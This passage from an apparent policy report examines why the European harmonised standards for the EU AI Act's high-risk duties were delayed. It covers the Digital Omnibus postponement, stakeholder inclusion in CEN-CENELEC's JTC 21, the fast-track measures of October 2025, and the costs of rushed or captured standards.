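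Three months before the meeting, the South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked the organisers to help poorer countries take part by paying for travel, holding regional consultations, allowing people to join online, and setting up working groups between the annual meetings. The Codex experience suggests working groups would help more than travel money, since they give delegates a draft to work on. The South Centre also wants civil society groups, researchers and companies to submit evidence while governments remain the main decision-makers, whereas in Paris companies signed alongside governments.

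Its complaint about fragmentation is harder for advocates of small groups to answer, because governments with few staff cannot follow AI talks in many places at once. Fort recommends running several groups in parallel, with the safety institutes keeping them consistent. This may work for countries that have an institute, but most countries without one will be unable to attend the meetings that each new group adds.

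Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. A year is probably enough for a declaration of principles, but Codex, which has nearly as many members as the UN, usually takes several times as long to produce a single standard.

### Who has to agree first

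The best argument for starting with a small group is that a few countries, above all the United States and China, host the most capable AI developers. A vote of 190 governments would not stop a company whose country had voted against the limit. Food is different, because an importing country can set its own cadmium limit and enforce it at the border. Limits on the most dangerous AI abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, therefore need the host countries' agreement, and it makes sense to seek that first.

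But this argument supports only a group that includes both the United States and China. China is not in the testing network, and neither country signed the Paris Call. The existing small groups are made up of countries that were willing to join, and the argument does not give them the priority it gives the host countries.

Critics of small groups object that latecomers inherit rules they did not shape, as new members of ICH did. A small group writing AI tests could also repeat ICH's mistake with its storage test for hot climates. If the group certified a model mainly on English tests, Kiswahili speakers could get less protection than the certificate implied. Submitting the group's text to SC 42 afterwards would probably not solve this, because late participants in standards bodies can seldom reopen the framework.

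The two arguments mostly apply to different parts of a standard. Host countries need to agree on the limits, but they have no special knowledge of which frauds are common in Nairobi or how a model refuses in Telugu. Countries outside the group could supply test conditions based on such knowledge from the start, and Kenya's ten tasks suggest that this takes few resources.

They would also have less chance to correct the rules later than hot countries had with medicines, because few small countries could block an online chatbot or offer a large enough market to persuade its developer to change the tests.

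## The delayed European standards for the AI Act

The European Union is one of the few markets large enough to make an AI developer change a product. Its AI Act requires companies to control the risks of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to European standards. The EU postponed the duties in July 2026, partly because the standards are late.

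Only European countries vote on these standards, so the case offers little evidence of what poorer countries would change. It is more relevant to whether inclusion slows safety rules down. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, requires the European standards bodies to help small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions take part. The AI Act is the clearest case of AI safety rules being held up while standards are written under a legal duty to include weaker participants.

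### Five years from committee to first standard

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. In June 2021 the two organisations set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. National bodies appoint experts, who draft each standard in working groups. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body and the national bodies vote. Normally the national bodies then vote again, in the Formal Vote.

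The European Commission checks the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a company following it complies with the matching parts of the law. A company can choose not to follow the standard, but then it has to prove compliance itself.

The dates up to September 2025 come from the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation that JTC 21's secretariat gave to EU governments.

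| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| Second quarter of 2025 | The Commission replaces its request and moves the deadline to August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures to finish by the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the first requested standard, and the EU postpones the high-risk duties |
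| October 2026 | The Commission cites that standard in the Official Journal |

The first deadline was 23 months after the request but only nine months after the law was published. Euronews (2025) reported in April that the standards had been due in August 2025 and that CEN-CENELEC now expected the work to continue into 2026.

The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must run. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, 41 months after requesting it. Codex standards take longer than that on average, and the international AI committee took just over three years to produce its own management standard. Much of the delay therefore comes from a deadline that few standards bodies would have met.

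The rest of the set is further behind. The secretariat named five foundational standards, on trustworthiness, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Of these, only the quality management standard appears among the major published texts in a 2026 fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website on standards. The standard on risk management, which many of the other duties depend on, was still in development.

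### The Digital Omnibus

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. For systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring software, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed both the late standards and governments that had not yet set up the authorities and testing bodies the Act relies on, so the dates might have moved even if the standards had been on time.

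The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have started the duties six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, or twelve months after for regulated products, according to the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. In that proposal, the dates that later became law were only the latest possible start dates.

That plan would have given companies on the drafting committee a reason to work slowly, since each month without a standard would have been another month without duties. Fixed dates remove most of this incentive, but some remains because the EU has now shown that it will postpone the duties if the standards are late enough.

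### Why the standards are late

The secretariat gave EU governments three reasons for the delay: the standards are complex and the first of their kind, reaching consensus and including different stakeholders' views take time, and wide interest in the committee had brought in many experts who had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, gives a similar list and adds that the EU was asking for standards on matters where no settled practice existed.

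Legal review also sent drafts back. In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts, according to the European Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. Late that year, the committee approved new scopes for both parts of the trustworthiness standard, and the risk management draft went to the Commission in December with a revised scope, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026).

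The Commission also examined whether an existing international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, could satisfy the Act's rules on quality management. It concluded that the standard could not, because the two define "risk" differently. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives. The AI Act defines it as the likelihood and severity of harm, so a company could manage risk well in ISO's sense while its software turned away qualified job applicants.

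Some of the time goes to procedures that are required even when the experts agree. The working group agreed unanimously on the quality management draft on 14 October 2025. The enquiry stayed open until 22 January 2026, CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June, and the Commission cited it exactly a year after the experts agreed.

### How much of the delay comes from inclusion

Two of these accounts, the secretariat's and Smith's, link the delay to the range of people on the committee, but neither includes an estimate of how many months this added. Smith calls JTC 21 one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025) puts attendance at the May 2025 plenary at more than 300 experts from 24 countries, with over 1,000 more in national committees. Little of that size results from the regulation's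 duty to include weaker groups, which works mainly through four organisations. Most of the experts who were new to drafting probably came because the subject mattered to their employers.

The order in which the drafts were finished also counts against blaming inclusion for the delay. The working group that finished first, with the quality management standard, has a convenor from Small Business Standards, one of the four organisations. The consumer body ANEC, another of the four, contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The subject was probably easier, since a quality management standard mostly describes procedures, and the same group's risk management draft took longer. But having a convenor from a weaker participant evidently did not hold the group back.

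Inclusion may still have slowed the work, because a committee that must hear trade unions and consumer groups has more objections to answer, and JTC 21 had no spare time. The evidence supports the view that inclusion added modestly to the delay, probably less than the late legal text and the lack of existing methods did.

### What the October measures cut

CEN and CENELEC's technical boards acted twice in the autumn of 2025. On 30 September they put off new projects unrelated to the AI Act until the requested standards had been through their enquiries, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Two weeks later they adopted measures that changed how the standards themselves are written:

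- A small drafting group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive "for information and final comments".
- If the vote at the enquiry was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish a standard without the Formal Vote.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) defends the package as exceptional and temporary, and says the boards consulted the four organisations first. It also says that if the Formal Vote is skipped, drafters will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

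That is the most harmful part for weaker participants. An organisation that cannot afford to follow a working group for three years can still read the draft at the enquiry and propose a change. The October measures leave the enquiry open but allow the committee to publish first and consider the proposal afterwards. Codex's shortcut skips the second round of comments, but only after a committee has dealt with the first.

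The small drafting group has a similar effect. Its members must already be active, which favours employers that can spare staff. Working groups can comment only on a finished draft, and finished drafts have been hard to reopen across the cases in food, medicine and management standards.

MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several key people involved opposed the move. ETUC's newsletter, which a task group on inclusiveness reviews, records concerns among "some experts" in the working groups and says the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan that took those concerns into account. The newsletter does not name the objectors or their organisations, so it is unclear how much of the opposition came from consumer and labour bodies, since company experts could also dislike losing a vote.

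According to ETUC's account in CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue standards" at the committee's meeting in Copenhagen that November. ETUC was in an awkward position because trade unions want the duties on hiring and workplace software to apply soon, but also want time to influence what the standards require.

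### Who sits on the committee

Nobody outside CEN and CENELEC can reliably count the companies and campaigners on JTC 21. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it holds no official statistics. The committee's membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and a code of conduct bars participants from disclosing each other's affiliations without consent.

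Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the committee. The Commission replied by citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This figure deserves caution because the results are on an internal platform and the experts described themselves. A consultant with corporate clients might well tick "independent", which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to declare whom they represent.

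Both claims could be true. Companies can be a minority of the members and still write most of the text, as industry's volume of comments on ISO 26000 suggests. The Commission argues that industry should have a central role, because drafting needs technical experts and companies are the main users of the standards.

The four organisations that meet the criteria in Regulation 1025/2012 for representing weaker groups differ in how much they do.

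| Organisation | Represents | Average EU funding a year, all subjects | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in all working groups |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

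The grants have to cover every industry that uses European standards, so only a fraction goes to AI. Still, weaker participants here have annual funding, legal recognition and some leadership posts, which is more than they have in most of the committees described above. Rights groups without legal recognition, such as 5Rights and Equinet, also take part.

Outsiders cannot tell whether broader participation has changed the text of the standards, because CEN-CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the organisations that take part. ANEC argued for clear requirements and accountability in the quality management standard, but without the drafts, outsiders cannot match its contribution, or anyone else's, to a clause. The documented gains are procedural, such as the task group, its public newsletter and the chair's plan for carrying out the October measures.

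The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, looked into this secrecy. Her letter in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) noted that an EU court had ordered access to finished harmonised standards but had not ruled on minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argued that drafts have no legal effect and that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

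### What a year's delay costs

The delay gives companies 16 more months to sell hiring or policing software in the EU without meeting the Act's high-risk duties. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, still apply. The delay affects systems that companies build on the most capable models, but not the models directly, because the Digital Omnibus left the Act's separate duties for general-purpose AI models in place.

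Some of the harm from the postponement will continue after it ends. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling that type without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A screening tool launched in November 2027 would qualify, whereas under the old dates only tools launched before August 2026 would have. Developers update AI products often, so many products may soon lose the exemption, but the exemption also gives developers a reason to leave a flawed design unchanged.

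Lawmakers asked the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those for products such as medical devices, and these must build on AI standards that the Commission has already cited. A month's delay to the risk management standard may therefore delay the combined standards that depend on it by a month too.

Rapid progress in AI makes a late standard more likely to describe old technology. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission's AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum in November 2026 on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. But a European standard finished on the original schedule would probably have included little about AI agents, which the international committee was only starting to add to its 2022 terminology in late 2025. Extra time helps only if drafters use it to update the text.

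### What a rushed or captured standard costs

A weaker standard can prevent more harm than a stronger one if it applies sooner and is improved quickly enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that biased hiring software wrongly rejects 10,000 qualified people a year. A careful standard would prevent 6,000 of these rejections a year. A rushed one would prevent 4,000 but apply a year earlier. The rushed standard would prevent 4,000 rejections in its first year, then 2,000 fewer each year than the careful one. It would prevent more in total only if a revision as strong as the careful standard replaced it within three years. If the revision took 41 months, as the first standard did, the rushed standard would prevent about 800 fewer rejections in total.

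CEN and CENELEC have promised to start on the next version as soon as they publish the first, and revising a text should take less time than writing one. But companies that have paid to comply with the first version will have reason to resist a stricter second one.

Before the Digital Omnibus, finishing a standard early in 2026 could have helped keep the August start date for the duties. Now the duties start in December 2027 regardless of when the standards are ready, so finishing sooner mainly gives companies more time to prepare. If companies need the six months the Commission proposed, the Commission must cite the standards by June 2027. To meet that date at the pace of the quality management standard, working groups had to agree on their drafts by June 2026. The temptation to skip the Formal Vote is therefore likely to persist, even though the EU has postponed its deadline by more than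 a year.

A captured standard, one that suits the companies it is meant to restrain, would do more harm under the AI Act than a weak ISO guideline, because the presumption of conformity gives it legal force. Suppose a standard required hiring firms only to "consider" testing for bias. A firm that considered testing and decided against it might be able to claim the presumption, and an applicant or regulator would have to argue that the standard itself fell short of the law.

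The Commission cannot rewrite the technical content of such a text, but it can refuse to cite it. Its checklist includes whether the requirements are clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. It could issue its own specifications instead, but in February 2026 it had no plans to. After citation, EU governments and the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection. Campaigners can also read the standard by then, but some companies will already have built their systems around it.
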